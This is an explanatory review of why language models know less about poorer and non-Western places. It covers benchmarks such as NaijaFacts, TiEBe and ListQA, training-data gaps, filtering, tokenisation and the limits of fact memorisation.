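# Closing regional and socioeconomic knowledge gaps in language models: de-biasing, fine-tuning and broader training data

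## What a knowledge deficit is, and what a remedy would have to do

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions about some parts of the world better than about others. For example, a model that correctly gives the total fertility rate of the United Kingdom (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates) will often get Nigeria's wrong, even though official bodies publish both figures. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions of this kind about Nigeria, the UK and the US. In English, the three strongest models got 66 to 79% of the British and American questions right and at most 29% of the Nigerian ones. So each of them must have been right about Britain and wrong about Nigeria on at least 37 of the 100 questions.

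Most of the technical remedies researchers have proposed change the data a model is trained on. Whether a remedy can work depends on why the Nigerian answer was wrong, which in turn depends on how a model learns facts.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In symbols, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens).

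A language model learns facts by adjusting to the text it is trained on. Training on the sentence "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" makes "Lilongwe" a little more probable after the words before it. After thousands of such sentences in different wordings, the model will answer almost any question about Malawi's capital correctly. After a single sentence, the change is slight, and adjustments for other text can erase it, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, their review of how models lose uncommon facts.

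Developers can train a pretrained model further in two ways. Continued pretraining is more next-token training on a new body of text, such as a few years of Brazilian newspapers. Its main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities as the new text changes its weights. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of example questions and answers, or of preferred and rejected answers, and mostly shapes how the model responds. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) write that, roughly, a model acquires its knowledge primarily in pretraining, while alignment, the later training towards human preferences, governs how it uses that knowledge.

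A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or simply retrieval, in which a search system fetches documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) compares the two by asking multiple-choice questions about listed companies, such as where a firm has its headquarters, with and without the opening paragraph of the firm's Wikipedia article. The model may only need to read the answer in the paragraph when it is provided, but otherwise a correct answer has to come from the weights or from a lucky guess among four options.

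### The deficit and four things it resembles

A model has a knowledge deficit when it is less accurate on facts about one place or group than on comparable facts about another. If it correctly answers a fraction *a* of the questions about Britain and a fraction *b* of the matching questions about Nigeria, its deficit for Nigeria is *a* − *b*.

The word "comparable" matters because a model's accuracy can vary widely by subject. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, it scored 98% on politics and 26% on official statistics. Comparing British politics with Nigerian statistics would therefore show a huge gap that had little to do with either country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) avoid this problem in *WorldBench* by asking for the same 11 statistics about some 200 countries. The definition applies equally to groups inside a country, such as rich and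 poor households, but matched questions are easier to write for countries because statistical agencies collect much the same figures everywhere.

A **representation gap** is a shortage of training text from or about a place or group. It may cause a knowledge deficit, but it is distinct from one. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of training datasets on average, and suggests that this scarcity probably explains why models recall Brazilian events less well than American ones. That is plausible, but a shortage of text does not always produce a deficit. The US has far more text online than the UK, yet the eight models in *NaijaFacts* averaged 50% on American questions and 49% on British ones. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that online prominence cannot account for Nigeria's deficit. That seems too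 strong, since Britain and America may both be well past the point where more text helps.

A deficit can also appear when an important source covers nearly all countries, as the World Bank's statistics do. Moayeri and colleagues think these statistics were probably in many models' training text, yet models recalled them less accurately for poor countries. The evidence that the models were trained on them is thin, because models only sometimes cited the World Bank and usually gave wrong numbers when they did. Even if the statistics were included, the rest of the web may repeat the figures for Britain far more often than those for Malawi.

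A knowledge deficit is different from weak command of a language, since a model can write fluent Portuguese and know little about Brazil. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction. Native speakers wrote its questions from local sources in 11 language groups, including Portuguese, instead of translating English ones. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) asked in English about news events in 22 countries, so that weak command of the national language could not lower the scores, and then repeated the questions in the national language where that was not English. For 10 of the 16 countries where the questions were repeated, switching languages changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average, so language was not the main cause of any deficits there.

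A model can also have learned a fact in one language but fail to give it when asked in another. When Afolabi and colleagues asked their British questions in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's largest languages, average accuracy fell to 27.5%, from 49% in English.

**Disagreement with a society's values.** Statistics can't settle a moral question, so a model's answers can be far from a society's views without the model being ignorant of that society. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares six models' answers to a moral questionnaire with those of people in various countries. The average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 1.96 for Ireland and 1.54 for Kenya, and five of the six models were further from the Irish respondents than from the Kenyan ones. Models tend to recall facts best about rich, English-speaking countries like Ireland, so teaching them more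 facts about Ireland would not obviously bring them closer to Irish opinion.

**Stereotyping** is attaching a trait to people because of the group they belong to. A model might give Malawi's infant mortality rate correctly but, when asked to rate how hard people work in different countries, put Malawians near the bottom just because they are poor. It can also overestimate or underestimate Nigeria's fertility rate without demeaning Nigerians. A method that stops the unfair rating therefore does not by itself teach the model any statistics.

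### One wrong answer, three possible histories

Chisomo District Hospital, a fictional hospital in Malawi, opened in 1974. A user asks a model in English when the hospital opened, and the model answers 1998.

The date may be an absent fact, meaning it appears nowhere in the training text. Perhaps it is in a handwritten ledger in the hospital office that nobody typed up.

Or the fact may be rare. The opening appears once in a PDF report from the health ministry and again in an old newspaper notice. The model was trained on both, but that was too little for it to recall the date reliably.

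Or the date may be an unused fact, which the model has learned but gives only under the right conditions. Suppose plenty of pages in Chichewa, a language widely spoken in Malawi, describe the opening, and the model answers 1974 only when the user asks in Chichewa. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) found real cases of this in models of that time. Several correctly placed a man named Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when the question was in Arabic, but failed in English and Swahili. Language is only one such condition. A nurse at the hospital who asks which malaria drug to try first might get American advice, and get Malawi's own guideline only after adding "in Malawi".

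The user sees 1998 every time. When a model lacks a fact, it produces a likely continuation instead of leaving a blank, and 1998 is a likely year for a hospital to open. Badhe and colleagues trace this to the training objective, under which a model can often achieve a lower loss on a rare fact by predicting something common and generic than by predicting the truth.

Accuracy scores therefore cannot distinguish the three histories, but other tests partly can. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to just before the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the missing piece. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights, if more than half of the model's gradable replies to either prompt were right, out of eight attempts.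 They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, asked without the article. Two of these questions followed the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Recall was worst for facts from little-visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from these pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63% of the stored facts from little-visited pages, compared with 85% from popular ones. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly.

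This seems to directly contradict *NaijaFacts*, which describes most of the Nigerian failures as facts absent in every language. The choice of facts probably explains much of the conflict. Everything in the Wikipedia study came from running prose that developers are very likely to have used in training, whereas 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report. Afolabi and colleagues themselves suggest that the problem is the form of the data, because the figures are public but available only in PDF tables. That would make many of the facts rare rather than absent.

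When they kept the questions in a Nigerian language but let the models answer in English, accuracy changed by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that the models were not merely struggling to phrase the answer, but it does not show that the fact was missing from the weights. They did not inspect any training data or prompt the models with the surrounding text of the report.

The Wikipedia test has a limitation too. If a model cannot complete the sentence about Chisomo's opening, the test cannot show whether the date appeared in the training text once or never. Someone would have to search that text to find out, which outsiders cannot do if the developer keeps it private.

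The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless for another. If the date is absent from the training data, somebody has to get it out of the ledger and into a form the model can read, either during training or when the question is asked. Repeating the existing text won't help, because that text doesn't contain the date. If the date is rare, repetition might be enough, and so might a few more documents that state it in different words. If the model already holds the date but doesn't use it, it needs neither repetition nor new documents. The remedy then is a better prompt, time to reason, or training that makes the answer available in English as well as Chichewa.

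Calderon and colleagues similarly match failures of storage with changes to pretraining, such as larger models or broader data, and failures of recall with later training or methods applied when the model is answering a question. *NaijaFacts* shows how hard it is to choose a remedy without a firm diagnosis. Its analysis favours retrieval from official tables over more pretraining, but its conclusion calls for adding the same statistics to training corpora.

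There are five main kinds of proposed remedy. Re-weighting changes how often training uses text that developers already have, or how much weight that text gets. A second approach adds non-Western text by collecting, digitising or translating it, and may train a finished model on it through continued pretraining. A third is fine-tuning on regional material, which includes curriculum-aware fine-tuning on material built from a country's school curriculum. This is unrelated to "curriculum learning", which means putting training examples in a helpful order. Algorithmic de-biasing alters a model's objective, internal activations, prompt or outputs to remove a systematic tilt towards or against a group, but adds no facts. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies it with documents when someone asks a question.

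## How large the gaps are, between countries and between income groups

In *WorldBench*, a 2024 test of how well models recall national statistics, Moayeri and colleagues found error rates about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. The pattern held across 20 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Those models are now several generations old. Statistics are also only one kind of fact, and a model that recalls Malawi's carbon emissions poorly could still correctly name the winner of its last election.

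### News events in 22 countries

*TiEBe* tests models on events instead. Almeida and colleagues built it from Wikipedia's year-by-year lists of notable events, which usually link to press reports. They took the lists for 22 countries and for the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025, and downloaded as many of the linked reports as they could. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a question and answer about each event. This produced 17,370 questions in English, and translating those about non-English-speaking countries added 6,076, for a total of 23,446. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the tested models' answers. A person marked 200 of them too and agreed with DeepSeek-V3 88.5% of the time, with DeepSeek-V3 slightly stricter.

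Almeida and colleagues tested nine models, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best. Twelve of the 22 countries were at least 20 points behind the United States. The largest gap, for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, was 41 points. Some of the events happened after the models' training data ended, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers repeated it using only events before 2023. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points.

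The pre-2023 scores for some countries are imprecise. Only 31 of the English questions about the Congo concern events before 2023, so chance in which events were listed could shift its score by up to about 17 points either way, which is not enough to produce a gap of 40 points. The selection of events also probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Wikipedia lists 3,843 American events for the whole period and only 185 Congolese ones, so the American questions presumably include many minor events, while the Congolese ones cover only the most prominent.

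Every question is based on a press report on the public web, so most of the older facts are likely to appear somewhere in the training data. Probably they are rare there, or the models have learned them but fail to use them.

Almeida and colleagues ranked countries by the models' average accuracy on pre-2023 events and compared this ranking with their rankings on four indicators from 2015. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

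| Indicator | Questions in English | Questions in the national language |
|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Human Development Index | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Almeida and colleagues take the first row to mean that models recall more about wealthier countries. But total GDP measures the size of an economy, so it ranks India above Canada and Nigeria above New Zealand. The Human Development Index, which combines income per person with schooling and life expectancy, is closer to what most people mean by a rich country. Its correlation in English is 0.55, compared with 0.73 for total GDP, though with only 22 countries that difference could be chance. The safest conclusion is that models know more about countries with large economies and educated populations, and that population size makes little difference.

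### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4.1 beat its predecessor GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set of events, but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Most of its lead therefore came from more recent training data.

The gap between British and Nigerian statistics that Afolabi and colleagues found in 2026 is about as wide as any in *TiEBe*, though it concerns a harder kind of fact. A much broader test followed in October 2026, when *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that each have a list of three to ten items as the answer. One question asks for the songs by Bruno Mars that were nominated for a particular award between 2010 and 2024. The score, F1, combines the share of a model's listed items that were right with the share of the right items that it listed.

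Models scored highest on South American, North American and European subjects and lowest on African and Asian ones. The order was much the same across companies and model sizes. Overall scores were low too. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 out of 100, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7 with reasoning.

The regional result needs some care because North America accounts for 78% of the questions, leaving about 2,000 for everywhere else. The question writers were also told to choose popular subjects, so the small South American set may lean towards very famous ones. That could explain why South America did so well, which national wealth would not predict.

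Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also tested whether the models were failing to recall the facts or just failing to arrange them into a list. When they gave the models the Wikipedia page containing the answer, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, but letting the models reason first, without the page, added only about 3 to 9. They conclude that reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. The knowledge may not be entirely missing, though, because every answer comes from a Wikipedia table, and most developers train on Wikipedia. Models may instead learn poorly from tables, which would also fit the Nigerian statistics buried in a PDF report.

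As of late 2026, Africa has ranked near the bottom in tests of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, on statistics, news and lists. Stronger models have appeared since the spring of 2026, when the newest models tested in *ListQA* were current. It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed, because the questions in the three tests are so different.

### Two studies that found no Western advantage

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, found no bias towards Western countries, although they had expected one. They gave eight open models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another, either at that moment or some hours later. The questions covered 289 places in 217 countries and territories. Llama 3 70B, the best model, got 56% of the simpler questions right and 33% of the harder ones. It did best on African countries and markedly worse on North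 America.

The questions were not equally hard everywhere, though. In a sample of 200 of Llama 3 70B's errors, about a quarter came from mishandling daylight saving time, which most of North America observes and most of Africa does not. That difference alone could lead to fewer errors on African cities, even if the model had as much information about Lagos as about Chicago.

Performance on the task also depends heavily on whether a model applies facts it can already state. When Holtermann and colleagues asked only for each place's time zone, Llama 3 70B was right 90% of the time. Yet nearly half of its sampled errors on the harder task involved the wrong time zone for at least one of the two cities. Writing the time zones into the question raised its accuracy on that task from 33% to 76%. Most of the improvement was for places whose time zones the models could already state.

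One of their findings does support the idea that rarity matters. They measured how familiar a place name was by the probability each model assigned to the sentence "I live in", followed by the city and country. Llama 3 70B's accuracy was more than 20 points lower for pairs of very unfamiliar places than for pairs of fairly familiar ones. Familiarity predicted accuracy even though region and national income did not. However, it is only a stand-in for how often a name appeared in training, which they could not check.

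In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) found the gap reversed, with models right on average 35% of the time for African countries and 24% for European ones. Hung asked four models, two Western and two Chinese, for 18 figures about AI in different countries, such as the number of AI patents or whether the government had published an AI strategy. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the figure in a reference database, and any other number counted as a fabrication. Of the 35,880 answers, 27% were right.

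Hung's first explanation is that a tolerance of 10% favours countries with small numbers. The example is a poor country with 44 AI publications, where an answer of 40 passes, and the United States with 15,000, where 12,000 fails. But the first answer is off by 9% and the second by 20%, so the example doesn't show that size matters. The rule is strict for very small counts, because if the true figure is 4, only an answer of 4 passes. Small numbers probably help most when the true figure is zero. Most countries passed no AI laws in 2023, and a model that answers zero by default will be right about all of them.

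The second explanation is more convincing because the hardest figures exist mainly for rich countries. For example, the database gives the total computing power used to train AI models for just 22 countries, and the total size of their models for 25. The four models got only 1.8% of these two figures right. They weren't asked for the same figures for countries like Malawi, so these failures lowered only the scores of rich countries.

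Hung tried to adjust for this with a regression that accounted for each question's theme, and the odds of a fabrication were still only about half as high for African countries as for European ones. But a single theme can include one figure available for 198 countries and another available for 34, so the adjustment removes only part of the problem. A fair comparison requires asking for the same figures about the same countries, as *WorldBench* did.

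### How a test can create or hide a gap

The format of a question can move a country from the bottom of a ranking to near the top. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested whether ten models knew which words people in each country use for everyday things. A car, for instance, is usually a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in much of Latin America. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a single word was used in a given country, and also picked all the right words from lists. Averaged over the models, Spain came first in both formats, while Equatorial Guinea came last on the yes-or-no questions and third on the lists.

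The difference between the two formats likely explains this. Scores on the lists depended more on how close a country's vocabulary was to Spain's, while yes-or-no scores generally depended more on how much digital text the country had. Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Africa, presumably has little text online but shares many words with Spain, so a model that defaults to Spain's words would score well on it without any information about the country. The same can happen on any subject where a rich country's answer is also correct for a poor one.

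A separate problem with yes-or-no questions is that some models nearly always answer no. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the words it should have and scored zero for 15 of the 21 countries, but it beat a simple baseline on the lists. Its zeros therefore reflect a bias against answering yes more than its knowledge of those 15 countries.

Translated tests can hide gaps because some of their questions are still about the United States. Developers often measure how well a model works in a language such as Swahili by translating MMLU, a popular English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions and judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. When they named a culture, it was Western 86.5% of the time. When they named a region, it was North America 64.5%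 of the time and Europe 20.4%.

One of these questions is about who tends to vote in American elections. Answering it correctly in Swahili requires an understanding of Swahili and some knowledge of America, but no knowledge of Kenya. A developer could therefore keep raising a model's Swahili score without improving its knowledge of East Africa.

The mix of subjects can also reverse a result. Across the full translated test, models did better on the questions that depend on culture than on the rest, but the rest included most of the science and medicine questions, which were harder for the models. In a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, models did worse on the cultural questions. Singh and colleagues also found that the ranking of the 14 models they tested shifted about twice as much on cultural questions as on the others. The best model on a translated test may therefore not be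 the best one for local knowledge.

An alternative to translating questions is to use ones that people in each country wrote. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected 197,243 of these from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages, ranging from school history papers to tests for driving and medical licences. GPT-4o answered about 77% of a sample correctly, but did much worse on some local material. In Greek, it averaged 71% overall and 54% on medical licensing questions. In Persian, it scored over 66% in geography and sociology, but 43% on professional certification exams.

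Scores on local exams are also hard to compare between countries, because nobody has made sure that a Greek medical exam is as hard as an Iranian one. Romanou and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of history exam within each language. GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu. Weak command of the language can't explain this, since it would have affected both exams. Regional history exams might go into finer detail, which would make them harder for anyone, but this comparison still avoids most of the faults of the others.

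The limit on answer length can also create a gap between languages. When GPT-4o could write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its average score rose by 3 points, but its score rose by 17 points in Uzbek and 13 in Armenian. In the languages that gained most, the model tended to explain the background before giving its answer, and the shorter limit often cut it off. The 50-token limit therefore made the model appear to know far less in Uzbek than it did.

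### Poorer people within a country

Almost all of this evidence compares countries. Within a country, how accurately a model describes poorer people differs from how useful it is to them. A model might describe a Malawian farmer's life accurately but be of little use to him because he asks his questions in Chichewa.

The best evidence on what models know comes from a study of life satisfaction. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used survey records of 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Four models were given each person's income, health, education and other details, and predicted that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary statistical regression was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's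 answers to the same survey.

In particular, the models underestimated how much income matters to life satisfaction in less developed countries. In the survey, life satisfaction rises steeply with income, and more steeply in less developed countries. All four models predicted a flatter rise that was nearly the same in more and less developed countries. They also greatly overestimated the importance of education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that this is because people so often write about education as a mark of success.

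The models seem to have absorbed a general impression of what makes people happy, mostly from the writing of richer people. Adding one document could supply a missing fact, such as Nigeria's fertility rate, but it wouldn't fix this, because no single document contains the answer.

Two of the study's other results are weaker evidence. The models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, but life satisfaction may be harder to predict there. They also made their largest errors about people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Any method that keeps its predictions near the middle of the scale will be furthest off for the unhappiest people, as the regression was, and the unhappiest people aren't always the poorest. The four models were also small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini, and stronger models might do better.

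People who are offline are a more extreme case, because they write almost nothing that a model could train on. They are often older or poorer than internet users, or live in remote areas. Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, asked four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42 survey questions bearing on health attitudes, 100 times each, and compared the spread of answers with that of real respondents. The models' answers were closer to the views of internet users and of countries where most people are online.

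However, the prompts did not describe any particular kind of person, so the result shows whose attitudes a model expresses by default. The same model might describe offline people quite well if asked about them. Attitudes are also more a matter of values than of fact. Gao and colleagues write that they accessed the models in May 2024 but list training data running to the end of that year, which makes it hard to put much weight on the details.

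Language probably has a large effect on how well models serve poorer users. The nine models in *TiEBe* were much less accurate when questions about Ethiopia were in Amharic and those about Papua New Guinea were in Tok Pisin than when the same questions were in English. This helps explain why accuracy correlates more strongly with human development when questions are in national languages (0.75) than when they are in English (0.55).

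Within Ethiopia, the people who can switch to English are presumably better educated and better off than those who can't. If so, when two Ethiopians ask the same question about their own country, the poorer one will tend to get the worse answer. Adding more facts about Ethiopia in English would do little for the poorer person, because the model's answers in Amharic already leave out some of what it can give in English.

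### Guessing and declining to answer

An accuracy score counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same, but a wrong answer can mislead the person asking. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right about the United States and 30 of 100 right about the Congo. If it always answers, 30% of its answers about the United States are false, and 70% of its answers about the Congo. Now suppose it declines 57 of the Congo questions it would have got wrong. It then gives 30 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so about 30% of its answers about the Congo are false, roughly the same as for the United States. Its knowledge deficit is still 40 points, but its answers about the two countries are about equally reliable.

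If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly and declines a fraction *d*, the share of its answers that are false is (1 − *a* − *d*) / (1 − *d*). Most of the tests in this section measure only *a*. *TiEBe* counts a refusal as wrong, which lowered the score of Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model that often declined even when the event came before its training data ended. Qwen2 72B lost more accuracy than any other model when the questions were not in English, largely because it declined more of them. Part of its drop therefore came from unanswered questions, which gave users less help but not false information.

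Don't-know answers made up fewer than 0.1% of the 35,880 answers from the four models that Hung tested, even though the basic question asked for a figure only if the model had the information. The models gave figures even for national computing power, where almost every answer was wrong, and a user had no way to tell these answers from the correct ones. This does the most harm in places that a model has the least information about, where people may also have few other sources to check its answers against.

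When Hung's question compared a country with its regional average instead of asking for the bare figure, fabrications fell from 76% to 67% of answers. Nearly all of the drop came from more correct figures, which rose from 24% to 32%, rather than from models declining to answer. The models may therefore have learned some of those figures but not given them when asked directly.

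## How the gaps arise during training

A model can state that Chisomo District Hospital, the fictional hospital in Malawi, opened in 1974 only if someone has written the date down and put it online. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, then has to find the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. The date has to appear often enough for the model to learn it, and later training has to leave the model able and likely to give it. A fact can be lost at any step, though researchers have measured some steps much better than others.

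### From the world to the web

Some facts, such as school attendance rates in some places, are never recorded, so no training method can teach them to a model. *On the Preservation of Africa's Cultural Heritage* (2024) cites figures showing that only half of African countries ran more than two comparable household surveys in ten years, and that only 29% have published household surveys with education data since 2005.

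People can also use the internet without publishing anything on it. About 80% of Peruvians have internet access and about 60% have WhatsApp accounts, as Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*. But WhatsApp messages are private, so they don't end up in a crawl of the public web. Peters and colleagues add that the text available on under-represented groups is often written by outsiders. A model trained mostly on travel writing about the Andes could learn a lot about Inca ruins but very little about how to get an appointment at a local clinic.

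The Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 datasets used to train AI. Peters and colleagues report that creators in Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2% of the content in these datasets, measured in tokens for text and in hours for speech and video. North American and European organisations accounted for 93% of the text. These shares have not improved significantly since 2013.

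The 0.2% figure is based on where the organisations that assembled the datasets are located, not where the text came from. If a lab in California compiles ten years of Brazilian newspapers, every token counts as North American. The audit therefore doesn't support the common claim that South American material makes up less than 0.2% of training data. Brazilian text alone probably exceeds that share. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* puts Portuguese at about 2% of the pages in a typical snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training datasets draw on. Most Portuguese text with an identifiable location seems to be about Brazil.

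The evidence on location comes from *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company. Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label documents from CulturaX, a multilingual web dataset, by whether they had cultural content and which country it concerned. For each of five languages, the table lists the leading countries and their shares of the cultural documents that had a location.

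| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74% | Portugal, 11% | United States, 1% |
| Spanish | Spain, 32% | Mexico, 13% | Argentina, 13% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 19% | Saudi Arabia, 11% | Morocco, 6% |
| English | United States, 18% | India, 8% | United Kingdom, 4% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia, 73% | Turkey, 3% | Eritrea, 2% |

A developer who adds Portuguese text is therefore adding mostly Brazilian text, so the number of languages in a dataset is a poor measure of which countries it covers. Angola and Mozambique are not among the top five countries for Portuguese, so each supplies at most 0.74% of the text, the share of the fifth country. Spain supplies the most Spanish text, well ahead of Mexico, which has more than twice as many people.

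### What filters discard

Developers discard much of the text that web crawlers collect. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* reports how much Portuguese text was lost at each step. Carefully extracting the main text from web pages yielded about 45 billion tokens per crawl, compared with 100 billion from taking all the text. Removing near-duplicates then eliminated 40% of the remaining pages. The researchers then tried two widely used sets of rules that reject documents based on features such as length or proportion of punctuation. One set removed about 20% of documents and the other 43%.

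These losses do not necessarily widen any gap, since developers also filter English heavily and the study did not compare regions. Still, filtering could hurt poorer places more. A pipeline that takes text from ordinary web pages will miss figures that exist only in PDFs, as most of the Nigerian statistics in *NaijaFacts* do. Rules that require a normal share of common words could also reject pages that are mostly numbers. These problems matter less for Britain, whose statistics also appear in news stories and encyclopedias.

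Developers can also select good text more easily in English than in other languages. Scoring pages by educational value and keeping the best gave promising results for the English dataset FineWeb. Its successor, FineWeb2, covers more than a thousand languages but has no such scores outside English. Scoring Portuguese pages therefore requires building a classifier first, as the Portuguese team did.

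The remaining text then goes through a tokeniser, which splits it into tokens. Badhe and colleagues explain that tokenisers tend to keep common English words whole but break rare names, and words from languages with little text, into many fragments. A model might process "London" as one token and "Chisomo" as three or four, which makes it harder for the model to learn that the fragments belong together.

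### How often a fact has to appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents that mention it. For each quiz question, they counted the documents in the training text of several open models that contained both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

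That is roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase, so doubling the number of documents would add only about 3 points. The count is rough, because only a third of the 300 matching documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

Obscure questions do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. There is also good evidence that having the documents in the training data causes the recall. Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done poorly on them.

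They concluded that more diverse training data would bring minimal benefit, because a fact that was rare in one of their five datasets was usually rare in the others too, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. However, all five were English collections, drawn largely from the web and Wikipedia. The result shows that more text of the same kind won't help much with rare facts, but it doesn't show what effect adding a different source, such as Malawian newspapers, would have.

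### How many facts a model can hold

It is hard to know exactly how often a real fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on generated biographies of up to 20 million fictitious people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

Because the details in the biographies were drawn at random, the amount of information a model had stored could be calculated in bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each contains log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. A whole biography contains 47.6 bits, excluding the name. A model's capacity in bits per parameter is the total it stored divided by its number of parameters, or weights.

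Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they encountered each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when they encountered it 100 times. Each appearance of a fact counts, whatever the wording, so a model encounters a fact that appears on 1,000 web pages 1,000 times in a single pass through the data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

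This suggests that lack of space does not explain why models miss most facts about poor countries. Suppose a developer wanted a model to learn 10,000 facts about each of 54 African countries, each containing as much information as a birth date. Those 540,000 facts would total about 9 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, they would take up only about 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The bigger obstacle is probably the rest of the training text. In another experiment, only one token in eight came from the useful biographies and the rest was junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored a twentieth as much of the useful information as they did without the junk. With 300 exposures they stored a third as much, and with 1,000 about three quarters. Mixing in other text therefore reduces learning of rare facts far more than common ones, and nearly all text on the web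 is unrelated to any given fact about Malawi. These models had at most half a billion parameters and learned artificial facts, so the exact ratios may not hold for large models trained on the web.

Variety of wording matters as well as the number of exposures. Models trained on a single fixed version of each biography stored nearly as many bits as those trained on many versions. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that knowledge from such repetitive text is almost impossible to extract in other tasks, even when the model has memorised it word for word. A model trained on a thousand copies of one press release about the hospital might store the date but be unable to answer a question about it. Removing duplicates may therefore do less harm than it appears to, as long as different accounts of the same event remain.

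More recent evidence confirms that recall of rare facts depends on model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but Li found no sign that they recall more facts.

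The relationship with size is probably somewhat weaker than that suggests, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so the test itself produces part of the pattern. Li also cites a newer estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's but of the same order of magnitude.

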